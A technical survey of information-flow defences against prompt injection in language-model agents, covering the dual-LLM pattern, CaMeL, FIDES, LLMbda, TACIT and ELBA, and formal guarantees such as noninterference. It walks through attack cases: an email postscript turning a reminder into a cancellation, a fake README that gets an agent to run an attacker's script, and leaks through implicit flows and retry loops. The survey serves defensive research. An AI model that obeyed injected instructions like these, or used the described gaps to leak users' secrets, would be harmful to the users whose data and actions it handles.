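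Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then to run the quarantined model on the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1". The controller replaces the name with the email's text, runs the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then asks the controller to display $VAR2 to Alice. It has read only the names $VAR1 and $VAR2, not the email or the summary. The contents of both variables are labeled untrusted, but the names are labeled trusted because nothing in the email affects them, so the planning conversation stays trusted.

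Willison called this solution "pretty bad" in the same post. It makes assistants harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the defence. An attacker can also use a manipulated summary to persuade Alice to, for example, paste private data into the attacker's website.

The pattern also leaves the arguments of tool calls unprotected. Two years later, Willison used the example of a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The privileged model chooses the sending tool, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The controller has no labels to check, so it would then send the document to that address, even though the attacker did not influence the choice of tool.

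Prompt Flow Integrity, a system by Kim and colleagues, also separates a trusted agent from an untrusted one with restricted privileges, and replaces untrusted data with an identifier. It adds guardrails that detect untrusted data flowing into privileged operations. In their motivating example, a user asks an agent to look up how to install a program and then install it. The agent finds a README file in a fake repository, follows it, and runs the attacker's script. The file need not contain anything that looks like an injected prompt, because installation guides consist of commands and the user asked the agent to follow one. Isolating the planner doesn't settle how to handle such a request, since the user wants text from the web to determine which commands run.

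### Writing the plan first

CaMeL, the defence by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps the two models and labels the data. The privileged model turns the user's command into a program before reading any untrusted data. According to Willison, the program is a sequence of steps in a Python-like language, and CaMeL checks the inputs and outputs of each step. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a tag, called a capability, to each value. In the version that Garby and colleagues formalise, a tag lists the sources that influenced the value and the components that may read it. The address extracted from the meeting notes has a tag that lists the notes as a source, so a policy on the sending tool can reject it.

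Having a program also reduces overtainting. The interpreter needs the conservative rule only when it queries the quarantined model, because the program text shows what every other operation depends on. A value computed from trusted inputs stays trusted even if another variable holds untrusted data.

The LLMbda agent that requests its whole plan up front works this way. Bob's address is untrusted because it came from the email. The subject and the fixed sentence are trusted because they were part of the plan, so they pass the sending tool's check. The attacker's postscript cannot turn this reminder into a cancellation. But it might get the isolated model to return a different address, and the tool in this example doesn't check the recipient. The messaging policy of Costa and colleagues requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the message, so an attacker might change the message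 but not the recipient. If Alice gave Bob's address herself, the agent could satisfy both policies.

When Garby and colleagues print the queue of outgoing mail, the subject and body are labeled untrusted. Adding the message to the queue is an operation on the whole record, so the address's label spreads to everything in it. This does no harm here because the check came before this step, but a program that later read the subject back from the queue would have to treat it as untrusted.

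Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. The interpreter treated a string as trusted even when it was built by inserting an untrusted value into a template. Another gap appears when a plan fails and CaMeL gives the error message to the privileged model and asks for a new plan. The loop that does this is ordinary Python outside the interpreter, so each attempt starts with a clean label, even though the error may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit the damage, but this carries no formal guarantee.

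A retry loop written inside LLMbda has the opposite problem, since a failed attempt would taint all later ones. Garby and colleagues solve this in their own agent, Randori, by letting the model test its plans on an invented bank account, where files contain placeholder text and payments do nothing. Errors from these tests cannot contain an attacker's words, so the model can learn from them and write its final plan before the agent handles real data.

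### Isolation as an ordinary program

CaMeL and FIDES have the separation between planner and quarantined model built into them. In LLMbda it is a short function. Leaving out the step that unpacks the parser's reply, the definition is

quarantine = λ*p*. fork (let _ = clear in @*p*).

Suppose the main conversation contains Alice's calendar and has the label (trusted, secret). The harness applies this function to a prompt *p* that contains Bob's email and has the label (untrusted, public). No secret or untrusted data has influenced the decision to apply it.

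1. The fork saves the main conversation together with its label.
2. The clear replaces the working copy with an empty conversation, which has the label (trusted, public).
3. Sending *p* raises the label of this conversation to (untrusted, public).
4. The response arrives, also with the label (untrusted, public).
5. The fork ends and restores the main conversation, which is still (trusted, secret). The program keeps the response as an untrusted, public value.

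The fork keeps Bob's email out of the main conversation, and the clear keeps Alice's calendar out of the query about the email. If a programmer forgot the clear, the model would read both together, and its response would be labeled (untrusted, secret). If the programmer forgot the fork, the email would replace the main conversation, and the agent could no longer take consequential actions. Neither bug would label untrusted text as trusted. The label stays with the text even when a mistake puts it in the wrong context, so tools that check labels will still reject it. By contrast, Willison feared that one mistake could undo the dual-LLM pattern.

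The language does not require a program to use this function. A program can put an untrusted response back into the main conversation, whose label then rises to (untrusted, secret). Garby and colleagues describe isolation as a policy that a program expresses. A program can also, for example, clear the main conversation after dealing with Bob's email and then start on Alice's restaurant booking. The empty conversation contains nothing from the email, so its label is trusted again and the booking can go ahead. However, the agent also loses everything else that Alice has told it.

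### FIDES and selective hiding

A planner that hides every tool result often hides more than it needs to. FIDES, the planner designed by Costa and colleagues, instead compares the label ℓ of each part of a tool result with the conversation's label *c*. If ℓ ⊑ *c*, then *c* ⊔ ℓ = *c*, so the model can read the part without changing the conversation's label. If ℓ ⋢ *c*, FIDES stores the part in memory and gives the model a name for it. Receiving a tool result therefore never raises the conversation's label.

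Suppose the mail server has authenticated the sender of Bob's email, so the address is trusted but the body isn't. The model then sees Bob's address and, in place of the body, a name such as #read_emails_0.body. It can request a call to the sending tool with the address written out and the body given by name, and FIDES substitutes the text just before the call. The choice of tool and the recipient are then trusted while the message is untrusted, and the messaging policy depends on this distinction. The basic planner can't express it, because the tool choice, recipient and message all come from the same tainted response.

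FIDES also gives the model two tools for working with hidden text. The inspect tool puts the stored text into the conversation and raises the conversation's label accordingly. Once the conversation is untrusted, FIDES stops hiding untrusted results, since they can no longer make its label worse. The query_llm tool runs a quarantined model on chosen variables and stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the conversation's label and the labels of the queried variables.

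All of this depends on labelling individual fields sensibly. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The model received the dates and amounts of the transactions, but any untrusted description stayed hidden. It classified a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading any description, which the policy allowed. But a person who sends money also chooses the amount, so a real bank might well want to treat amounts as untrusted too. FIDES would then have hidden the amount that the model acted on.

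### Which tasks a planner can do safely

Hiding data costs nothing if the agent can decide what to do without it, as it can in the data-independent tasks of the previous section. In symbols, let ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve task *t* when the datastore starts as *d*, ignoring queries to the model. Then *t* is data independent if

⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection runs over all the datastores in which the task may arise. Otherwise it is data dependent. The examples that Costa and colleagues give fit this definition only if a name like #read_emails_0 counts as the argument of a call, rather than the text it stands for, because the text of the emails obviously varies.

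Three tasks show the difference. Each begins by reading the top three emails in a mailbox, and the policy requires the model to generate every tool call from trusted inputs.

| Task | Basic planner | Variables only | Variables and quarantined model | FIDES, revealing a yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the emails to a colleague | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Send the colleague a summary | Unsafe | Only by inspecting, so unsafe | Safe | Safe |
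| Create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting | Unsafe | Only by inspecting, so unsafe | Only by inspecting, so unsafe | Safe under a relaxed policy |

The basic planner can do all three tasks, but it always requests the second tool after the emails have entered the conversation. Forwarding needs only variables, because the model can pass the emails on by name. Summarizing requires some model to read the emails. If the planner inspects them, its request to send the summary comes from an untrusted conversation, but if the quarantined model writes the summary, the planner needs only the name of the result. Forwarding and summarizing are both data independent, because the tool calls are the same whatever the emails contain.

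Creating the event is data dependent, because whether the planner should do it depends on what the mailbox contains. If everything is hidden from the planner, including the quarantined model's answers, it cannot make that decision. Costa and colleagues therefore have the quarantined model answer only yes or no to whether there is a meeting request, and the planner inspects the answer. Even this breaks the policy, since the answer comes from untrusted emails, so they relax the policy for answers too small to contain an injected prompt, an exception examined in a later section. If the answer is yes, a second quarantined query extracts the date, time and participants, which the planner passes to the calendar tool by name. An attacker who causes a false yes can therefore also choose the details of the event.

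How much these methods help depends on what people ask agents to do. Costa and colleagues sorted the user tasks in AgentDojo by hand and classed 5% of the simulated office tasks as data dependent, along with 10% of the travel tasks, 42.9% of the Slack tasks and 43.8% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The other 90% of the travel tasks were data independent but needed a quarantined model, so no travel task could be done with variables alone.

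Alice's original reminder can also be a data-independent task. The planner fetches Bob's email, asks the quarantined model to write a reminder with the time and place, and sends the result to Bob by name. This satisfies the policy, but the attack from the first section can still succeed because the quarantined model reads the postscript and may write a cancellation instead. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email might similarly tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A policy could also require trusted arguments, but it would then forbid forwarding or summarising untrusted emails.

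### Measuring what influenced the response

All these designs keep the conservative rule and reduce how much untrusted text reaches the planner. Other researchers have tried to improve the rule by identifying which messages actually influenced a response and joining only their labels.

Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies a subset of the messages that influence the response, then discards the original response and generates a new one from that subset alone. The new response is about as useful and may have a better label.

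The second step, querying the model again without the dropped messages, keeps mistakes about influence from producing a false trusted label. Suppose an attacker sends Alice two emails with the same postscript requesting a cancellation. If either email is removed, the model still sees the request in the other, so a test that removes one message at a time could show no influence from either. Labelling the original response using that result would mark the cancellation as trusted. If the system instead drops both emails and queries the model again, the model can't copy the postscript because it is no longer in the input. The conservative rule then labels the new response correctly, based on the shorter conversation. A mistake about influence makes the response worse, but it doesn't cause the attacker's text to be labelled as trusted.

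The attacker can still affect which messages the system keeps, because the selection depends on all of them. This is an implicit flow of at most *n* bits for *n* messages, since there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and the new response's label doesn't account for it. The label is therefore provably correct about copying but only approximately correct about influence in general.

RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2025, also estimates which parts of the conversation the next step depends on, either by asking a second language model or by looking at attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. When it can't establish that a tool call is safe, it asks the user to confirm. Both methods of estimating can be wrong. An injected prompt might mislead the second model too, and a low attention weight doesn't prove that the response would have been the same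 without the token. If the harness withholds the text judged irrelevant from the model, the argument about regenerated responses applies here too. If it only ignores that text's label, an error can give the attacker's text a trusted label.

Geometric information flow (GIF) measures how strongly an input influences an output, rather than recording only whether it does. Columbia University's DAPLab (2026), in *GIF*, presents the method as an answer to what it calls taint explosion under coarse labels, and describes it as "locally sound". According to a short summary, PulseAugur's *New Geometric Information Flow framework enhances LLM security*, GIF uses the model's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with small changes in each input, and detects leaks of sensitive information better than attention-based methods do.

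"Locally" presumably means that the guarantee covers small changes around the text that the model actually received. This is weaker than noninterference. Suppose *f*(*x*) is 0 when *x* is below 5 and 1 otherwise. At *x* = 3 the rate of change is zero, so a local measurement finds no influence, yet changing 3 to 7 changes the result. An attacker can make large changes, such as replacing the whole postscript. To turn the measurement into a label, someone also has to decide how much influence is small enough to ignore, so treating a response as trusted because the number is low is a judgement about risk, even if the mathematics is exact. Computing a Jacobian also requires access to the model's internals, which most developers who use a commercial model over the internet do not have.

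## What "does not alter the computation" can mean

A trusted label on a message could mean that nobody copied untrusted text into it, or that untrusted text had no influence on it at all. Other guarantees fall between these two. Some make an exception for programs that never finish, and others are stated in terms of probabilities because a model picks its words partly at random. An agent can satisfy one guarantee and violate another, so it matters which one a proof establishes.

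The definitions are easiest to follow when they are about secrets, such as what an outsider can learn about Alice's private calendar. Replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" gives the versions for injected prompts.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues chose the weakest of these guarantees for FIDES. Two datastores are low-equivalent, written *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, if every public item has the same value in both. For example, they are low-equivalent if the only difference is that Alice's doctor's appointment, a private item, is on Tuesday in *d*₁ and on Thursday in *d*₂.

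Now run the agent from *d*₁ and note what each tool call does to the datastore. Together, these changes form a function *g* from datastores to datastores. (A query to the model leaves the datastore alone, so it adds nothing to *g*.) The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run and every *d*₂ =_L *d*₁,

*g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂).

The same steps must produce the same values for all public items whether they are applied to datastore *d*₁ or *d*₂. A tool that attaches Alice's calendar to an email for Bob fails this test, because the same step puts "Tuesday" in the outbox for *d*₁ and "Thursday" for *d*₂.

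Suppose instead that the agent reads the calendar and then forwards one of two public emails to Bob, the first if the appointment is on Tuesday and the second if it is on Thursday. The run from *d*₁ gives the function "put the first email in the outbox", and the run from *d*₂ gives "put the second email in the outbox". Each function has the same public effect on both datastores. The definition never compares the two functions, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy even though Bob can work out the day from the email he receives. This is an implicit flow, in which the secret affects the choice of action without being copied. FIDES's confidentiality policy also allows it if the agent passes the recipient and the email by name, because the policy checks the labels of the data being sent and all of that data is public.

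The appendix to the FIDES paper gives an equivalent definition in terms of knowledge. The public effects of *g* must not change the set of starting datastores that the attacker cannot rule out. The attacker here may examine what the steps did but is not allowed to draw any conclusion from the fact that the agent took them.

Taken literally, the definition permits still more. A tool's arguments come from the model's latest message, and *g* fixes them at their values in the actual run. If the model reads the calendar and then writes "Alice sees her doctor on Tuesday" in an email, *g* is the function that adds that sentence to the outbox. It has the same effect on both datastores, so the run passes. FIDES's enforcement is stricter than the definition here. It would refuse to send the email to anyone who may not read the calendar, because the sentence inherits the label of the conversation that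 produced it.

Costa and colleagues stop at explicit secrecy because, under noninterference, an agent could hardly use a tool with public effects after reading a secret. They expect the remaining leak to be limited, and point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. Their argument is strong for the ordinary planner loop, where every step depends on everything the model has read, but weaker for an agent that runs a program written in advance, since the program text can show that a particular message does not depend on the calendar.

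Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. They clearly are in a conversation with a language model, because the text that the model reads also determines what the agent does next. Garby and colleagues also object that leaks through control can be efficient. For example, if an agent chooses one of 16 public emails, its choice conveys four bits. Four such choices can distinguish 16⁴ = 65,536 possibilities, which is more than enough for a four-digit PIN.

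The same paper credits FIDES with a noninterference theorem for its agent loop, although elsewhere it describes the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES as explicit secrecy. The FIDES appendix that defines explicit secrecy covers only confidentiality. It contains a step-by-step semantics, a lemma and the definition in terms of knowledge, but no theorem about integrity. The credit may refer to another version of the FIDES paper, or it may rest on the fact that explicit secrecy amounts to noninterference for one path at a time. FIDES does check integrity labels before consequential calls, but that check is a policy, and a theorem would require defining what those labels mean.

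### The branch that does not run

Noninterference lets the agent's runs from *d*₁ and *d*₂ take different paths but requires their public results to match. The agent that forwards one of two emails violates noninterference because Bob receives a different email in each run.

To enforce noninterference, the harness has to track influence through branches. The program-counter label does part of this. While the program is inside a branch that secret data selected, everything it writes becomes secret. But a branch that the program skips writes nothing, and skipping it can still reveal something. According to Garby and colleagues, J. S. Fenton described the classic example in 1974, and Denning turned it into ordinary program code in the 1976 paper that introduced the lattice of labels. Here is a version in which *busy* is a secret from Alice's calendar:

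```
1   a := true;  b := true
2   if busy then a := false
3   if a then b := false
4   if b then send a greeting to an outsider
```

Suppose that whenever the program assigns a value to a variable, the harness labels the variable with the join of that value's label and the program-counter label.

| Line | If Alice is busy | If Alice is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* and *b* are true and public | *a* and *b* are true and public |
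| 2 | *a* becomes false and secret | Skipped, so *a* stays true and public |
| 3 | Skipped, so *b* stays true and public | *b* becomes false and stays public |
| 4 | *b* is true, so the greeting goes out | *b* is false, so nothing goes out |

The outsider receives a greeting exactly when Alice is busy. Line 4 branches on *b*, which is public in both runs, so a check at the sending tool finds nothing wrong. The mistake happens on line 3 when Alice is busy. The program skips the assignment to *b* because of a secret, and the fact that *b* is still true reveals this. However, the harness follows only one run, and that run has no assignment to *b* for it to label.

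Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan introduced a remedy in 2009, known as no sensitive upgrade. A program may assign to a variable only if

*pc* ⊑ the variable's current label.

If Alice is busy, the program-counter label on line 2 is secret and *a* is public. Secret data may not flow to a public place, so the program stops. If Alice is free, the program runs to the end and sends nothing, so the outsider gets no greeting in either case.

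The rule stops the program in one run, even though labelling *a* secret would have been correct there. In the other run, the program skips line 2 and *a* keeps its public label. If the rule did not stop the first run, the two runs would reach line 3 with different labels on *a*, so the label itself would depend on the secret.

This also blocks harmless programs, such as a version of this one that never uses *a* after line 2. A programmer can avoid the problem by labelling *a* and *b* secret on line 1, before the secret has any influence. Both runs then reach line 4 with a secret *b*, and when Alice is busy the sending tool can block the send because the program-counter label is secret.

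LLMbda has no mutable variables, but its conversation changes, so its version of the rule applies when a program sends a prompt. In one example by Garby and colleagues, a program tells the model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set *x* to true. Finally, it asks for the value of *x*. When the secret is true, the interpreter stops before sending the second message, because the branch depends on the secret and the conversation is still public. For integrity, the rule similarly prevents a branch that depends on Bob's email from adding a message to a conversation that is still trusted.

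### Two reported gaps in CaMeL

CaMeL blocks sending an email from inside a branch that depends on a secret. But according to Garby and colleagues, its interpreter raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so it is vulnerable to the example in the table. They consider this an easy mistake to make. They also note that the CaMeL paper calls formalising the system a "crucial direction" for further work.

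The second gap is the retry loop described earlier, which runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of about one bit per run, but the outer loop can react to that bit and start another attempt with clean labels. Over enough attempts the whole secret can leak, even if the guarantee holds for each attempt.

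### Programs that do not finish

Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, the two runs of the greeting program still differ, because the program stops when Alice is busy and finishes when she is free. Anyone who can tell whether it finished learns whether she is busy, so the program violates noninterference if termination counts as observable. It does satisfy termination-insensitive noninterference, which requires only that the public results match whenever both runs finish.

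Nearly all practical systems provide only this weaker guarantee. Avoiding the exception would require proving that code affected by secrets always finishes, and would rule out stopping a program for any reason that depends on a secret. LLMbda relies on such stops, since a failed label check leaves a program stuck. A refused tool call therefore counts as a failure to finish in its theorems, just as an endless loop does.

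The exception can let a program leak an entire secret. Suppose a program sends the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on to an outsider, and enters an endless loop after sending Alice's PIN. It never finishes, whatever the PIN is, so it satisfies the guarantee trivially. But an outsider who receives each number as the program sends it learns the PIN from the last one. In LLMbda, the outgoing messages are part of the program's data, and the theorems compare them only if the program finishes, whereas an agent connected to a real mail server would send them while it was still running.

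### When the model answers at random

When the model's output is random, two runs from the same datastore can end differently, so comparing individual runs no longer works. Comparing the sets of possible results is too weak, because it ignores how likely each result is. Suppose an agent shows the model Alice's calendar and passes on its yes-or-no answer, which is "yes" with probability 0.9 if Alice is busy and 0.1 if she is free. Both answers are possible in both cases, but an outsider who thought the two cases equally likely before receiving a "yes" should now be 90% sure that she is busy.

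Probabilistic noninterference therefore compares the probabilities of groups of final states, where each group contains all the states that look the same to the observer. The computation must have the same total probability of ending in each group from any two starting states that look the same to the observer. The probability of not finishing must then also be the same, since it is one minus the sum of these totals.

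To allow for programs that don't finish, Garby and colleagues replace "the same" with "compatible". A program's results form a partial distribution, which assigns probabilities to outcomes but may add up to less than 1. Two partial distributions μ and ν are compatible if some partial distribution ω, with total at most 1, satisfies

μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every outcome *q*.

Roughly, this means that one could make the two programs agree by letting them finish more often. The smallest candidate for ω takes the larger of μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) for each outcome *q*, so we only need to check whether these maxima add up to at most 1.

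Suppose the observer can distinguish two outcomes, A and B. If Alice is busy, the program ends in A with probability 0.6, ends in B with probability 0.2, and doesn't finish with probability 0.2. If she is free, these probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The maxima are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which add up to 1, so the distributions are compatible. If the probabilities of A and B when Alice is busy were 0.7 and 0.2, the maxima would add up to 1.1, and no suitable ω would exist.

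| | (0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger probability for each outcome | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.4) |
| Total of these | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Statistical distance | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Average probability of not finishing | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Compatible | Yes | No |

The statistical distance, Δ, is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions. For the compatible pair it is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. Garby and colleagues prove that the distance between compatible distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing, so this average bounds how much the program leaks. In this example the distance equals the average, so the leak is as large as the bound allows.

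The converse is also true, and a short calculation shows why. The larger of two numbers *a* and *b* is (*a* + *b* + |*a* − *b*|)/2. Adding this up over all outcomes gives

total of the maxima = 1 − (average probability of not finishing) + Δ.

The total is therefore at most 1 exactly when Δ is at most the average probability of not finishing, so the bound is equivalent to the definition.

The guarantee becomes very weak if the program often fails to finish. Suppose the model picks A or B with equal probability, and the program then gets stuck on B if Alice is busy and on A if she is free. The probabilities of finishing with A and B are (0.5, 0) if she is busy and (0, 0.5) if she is free. These distributions are compatible, but whenever the program finishes, its result reveals whether Alice is busy. Since refused calls count as not finishing, the theorem may allow a sizeable leak from an agent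 that its own policies often block.

### Why ignoring unfinished runs does not work

Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that leaves out the runs that don't finish, scales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compares them. They found that it was wrong because it would reject the compatible pair (0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4). Dividing the first by its total of 0.8 gives (0.75, 0.25), while dividing the second by 0.9 gives about (0.56, 0.44).

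Yet a program can produce that pair even if the secret affects only whether the program finishes. Suppose the model picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, whether or not Alice is busy, and the program uses a further reply from the model as a coin flip or die roll to decide whether to get stuck. If Alice is busy, the program gets stuck in half of the runs that pick B, so the probability that it finishes with B falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If she is free, it gets stuck in a sixth of the runs that pick A, so the probability that it finishes with A falls from 0.6 to 0.5. For any fixed sequence of replies from the model, the run where Alice is busy and the run where she is free have the same result if both finish, so a termination-insensitive guarantee should accept this program.

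Rescaling can make the definition too strict, but not too loose. If two partial distributions rescale to the same full distribution, that distribution is at least as large as both, so they are compatible.

A program that satisfies the guarantee can violate it when placed in a retry loop. If an outer loop reruns the program until it finishes, and the runs are independent, the final result has exactly the rescaled probabilities. With the compatible pair, the loop ends in A with probability 0.75 if Alice is busy and about 0.56 if she is free. Because the loop always finishes eventually, these are full distributions, which are compatible only if they are equal. They differ, so the loop violates the guarantee. A harness that tracked labels through the loop would have to treat the decision to retry as dependent on the secret.

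Garby and colleagues also prove that compatibility reduces to the simpler definitions in two cases. If the model is deterministic, each run has at most one outcome, and the condition becomes ordinary termination-insensitive noninterference. If the program always finishes, both distributions add up to 1, and the condition becomes exact probabilistic noninterference.

They derived the definition from a general method by Sebastian Hunt, David Sands and Sandro Stucki for weakening guarantees to allow for programs that don't finish. They then discovered that Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar had proposed essentially the same condition in 2011 for programs that make random choices, and that Dominique Unruh had an equivalent one for cryptography. Three groups reached the same condition while working on different problems, which is some evidence that it is the right one. Garby and colleagues prove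 that every LLMbda program satisfies it unless the program deliberately relabels data, and the proof includes programs that run code written by the model.

### What this means for injected prompts

For integrity, the observer sees only trusted values, so two runs that differ only in Bob's email look the same at the start. Two conversations look the same if they are identical or both untrusted. By the theorem, the trusted results of the two runs then have compatible distributions. The attacker's text can change anything labeled untrusted, but it cannot replace one trusted result with another.

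This protects the subject and text of the reminder, but not Bob's address, in the LLMbda agent that plans before it reads any email. It protects no part of the message in the ordinary planner loop, so the theorem still holds if the agent sends a cancellation instead of the reminder.

The exception for programs that don't finish also applies to integrity. The attacker may be able to make the agent fail, so that Alice's reminder never goes out. A retry loop can sometimes let the attacker do more. Suppose the model is equally likely to plan an email reminder or a calendar invitation, and the attacker's text makes the email plan fail. The distributions over (email, invitation) are (0.5, 0.5) without the attack and (0, 0.5) with it, which are compatible. But if a loop outside the tracked program keeps asking for new plans until one succeeds, Alice's agent will always send a calendar invitation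 when attacked. The attacker has then chosen between two trusted plans without writing either. Randori avoids this because it retries on invented data, before it reads Bob's email.

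## What type checking can certify about agent-written programs

LLMbda and FIDES check labels while an agent is running. A type checker analyzes a program's text before it runs, and either rejects the program or certifies something about every way it could run. In the simplest case, the checker gives each expression a type, such as Int or String, and applies rules about how types combine. The sum of two Ints is an Int, but no rule gives a type to the sum of an Int and a String, so the checker rejects any program that contains such a sum. A type system is sound if no program that passes can produce the errors it excludes, whatever the input. The checker also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that adds an Int to a String on a line that never runs, because no checker can decide in every case which lines will run.

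Types can certify something about leaks or injected prompts only if they also record a program's effects, which are the things it does besides computing its result, such as writing a file or sending a message. In Haskell, a function from Int to Int can only compute, while a program that uses files or the network has a type that begins with IO. Anything that runs an IO program must have an IO type too, so nobody can hide an effect inside a function whose type doesn't include IO.

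A developer normally checks a program once, before releasing it, but an agent's program does not exist until the model writes it, after Alice makes her request and sometimes after the agent has read Bob's email. The developer can check the harness in advance, leaving a hole for the model's code and specifying the type that the code must have. The harness then checks each piece of code when it arrives. *LACUNA* (2026) builds agents around such holes, and the code that fills one can use only the resources in scope at that point. If the code queries the model again, the harness must later check the new code too. The harness applies the same check whatever led the model to write the code, including an attacker's instructions.

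### Tracking what code can reach

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have the model write Scala 3 programs for a system called TACIT. A capability is an unforgeable value that a program must hold to use a resource, such as a particular file. Capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, records in each value's type which capabilities the value can reach. Suppose `outbox` is a file that the agent may write to. A function that appends its input to this file has the type `String ->{outbox} Unit`, where the braces list the capabilities it uses and `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function of type `String -> Int`, without braces, is pure, which means that it can compute a result but cannot reach any capability.

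TACIT wraps private data in a type called Classified, which the agent's program cannot unwrap. The program can only give a pure function to the `map` method, which applies the function to the hidden value and wraps the result again. Here is an example adapted to Alice's calendar:

```
val cal: Classified[String] = readClassified("calendar.txt")
val n   = cal.map(text => text.length)                    // accepted
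val bad = cal.map(text => { outbox.append(text); text })  // rejected
```

The compiler accepts the second line because measuring the length of a text is pure. It rejects the third line because the function uses `outbox`. Even the accepted line reveals nothing about the calendar to the model. If the program prints `n`, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, and the number appears on Alice's terminal.

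The rejected line is an explicit flow because it copies the calendar. The same rule catches implicit flows. A function that appends "yes" to the outbox if the calendar mentions a doctor copies nothing from the calendar, but it also uses `outbox`, so the compiler rejects it. The earlier program that greets an outsider only when Alice is busy fails for a similar reason. Its test on *busy* would have to go inside `map`, and changing a variable outside the function counts as an effect. The compiler checks the line that makes the change even if a run skips that branch.

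Types also limit how long a capability lasts. A program requests access to part of the file system by calling `requestFileSystem("/data")` with a block of code that may use that access. If the block tries to return a function that would read a file later, the compiler rejects the code because the function's type refers to the file-system capability, which has no meaning outside the block. The agent therefore cannot keep the access for use later in a long session.

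TACIT leaves many checks to run time. The compiler does not know which files lie under "/data", so the library raises an error when a program asks for a path outside it. The library also checks requested commands and network hosts against lists of permitted ones. A function inside `map` could raise an exception whose message contains the calendar, so the harness catches exceptions and can wrap them as classified. Timing leaks are out of scope. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a function that leaks a bit by taking longer for some secrets than for others. The compiler also cannot check an external program that the agent starts, so the guarantee then depends on how harmless the permitted commands are.

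These rules protect secrets, but Alice's cancellation is an integrity problem. If the harness gives the model Bob's email as ordinary text, the postscript can influence the next program the model writes. A program that sends Bob a cancellation uses the same capability as one that sends a reminder, so both pass the check. Odersky and colleagues accept this and promise only that the influence cannot give the agent capabilities it doesn't already have.

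The harness could instead deliver the email as Classified, so that the model never reads the postscript. But the sending tool takes an ordinary String, and under the strict rule nothing computed from the email can become one. The agent could not send the legitimate reminder if it had to contain Bob's meeting time. When Odersky and colleagues adapted TACIT to AgentDojo, they wrapped emails and bank files as Classified. However, their instructions to the model mention side effects inside `map`, and the signatures of the payment and email tools list no capability, so this version seems to let the tools run inside supposedly pure functions. That would make many more tasks possible, but the types would no longer show that classified text stays out of outgoing messages.

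No theorem yet covers TACIT as a whole. Machine-checked proofs exist for the basic type system of capture checking. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds one in Lean for an extension that sorts capabilities into kinds, so that a type can exclude all capabilities of one kind without listing them individually. These proofs cover small model languages. Agent code runs in safe mode, a restricted part of Scala that forbids features such as unchecked type casts, which would let a program drop a capability from a type. Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode's guarantees still need a further argument. Library authors can also mark a module as safe when the compiler cannot confirm it, but they are then responsible for proving that it is.

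Models seem able to write the unfamiliar language. On τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote typed Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. Between 0.3% and 8% of their Scala snippets needed a retry. In the paper's own security test, which included injections and direct requests for secrets, no secrets leaked under TACIT in 131 trials with either of two models. Without the wrapping, secrets leaked in 2 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 11 with MiniMax M2.5.

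### One typed program for the agent and its harness

TACIT type-checks only the snippets that the model submits, and the rest of the agent can be written in any language. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead puts the whole application into one typed language. Its Haskell library, ELBA, provides a function `agent`, which takes a prompt and a list of definitions that the model may use, and returns a value of whatever type the surrounding program requires. When the call runs, ELBA requests a Haskell expression of that type from the model, type-checks it, and runs it if it passes. If it fails, ELBA sends the compiler's error message to the model and requests another expression.

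The expected type serves as the policy. If it is Int, the model's code may compute an integer and do nothing else. A user who asks an online calculator to delete the server's files and then work out a factorial may well get the model to write a program that does both, but that program has an IO type and never runs. (Haskell has a few functions that disguise effects, and a compiler setting called Safe Haskell excludes them.)

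Most agents need some effects, so the developer defines a type that permits only those. The main example in the paper is an agent that compiles bibliographies, in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines an effect type BibIO with three operations, which search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to a file. A fetched entry has the type Trusted Bib, and only the library can create values of this type. The first program below passes the check and the second does not:

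```
good :: BibIO ()
good = do
  hits <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
  bib  <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
  appendToBibFile bib

bad :: BibIO ()
bad = writeFile "refs.bib" "@article{invented2026, ...}"
```

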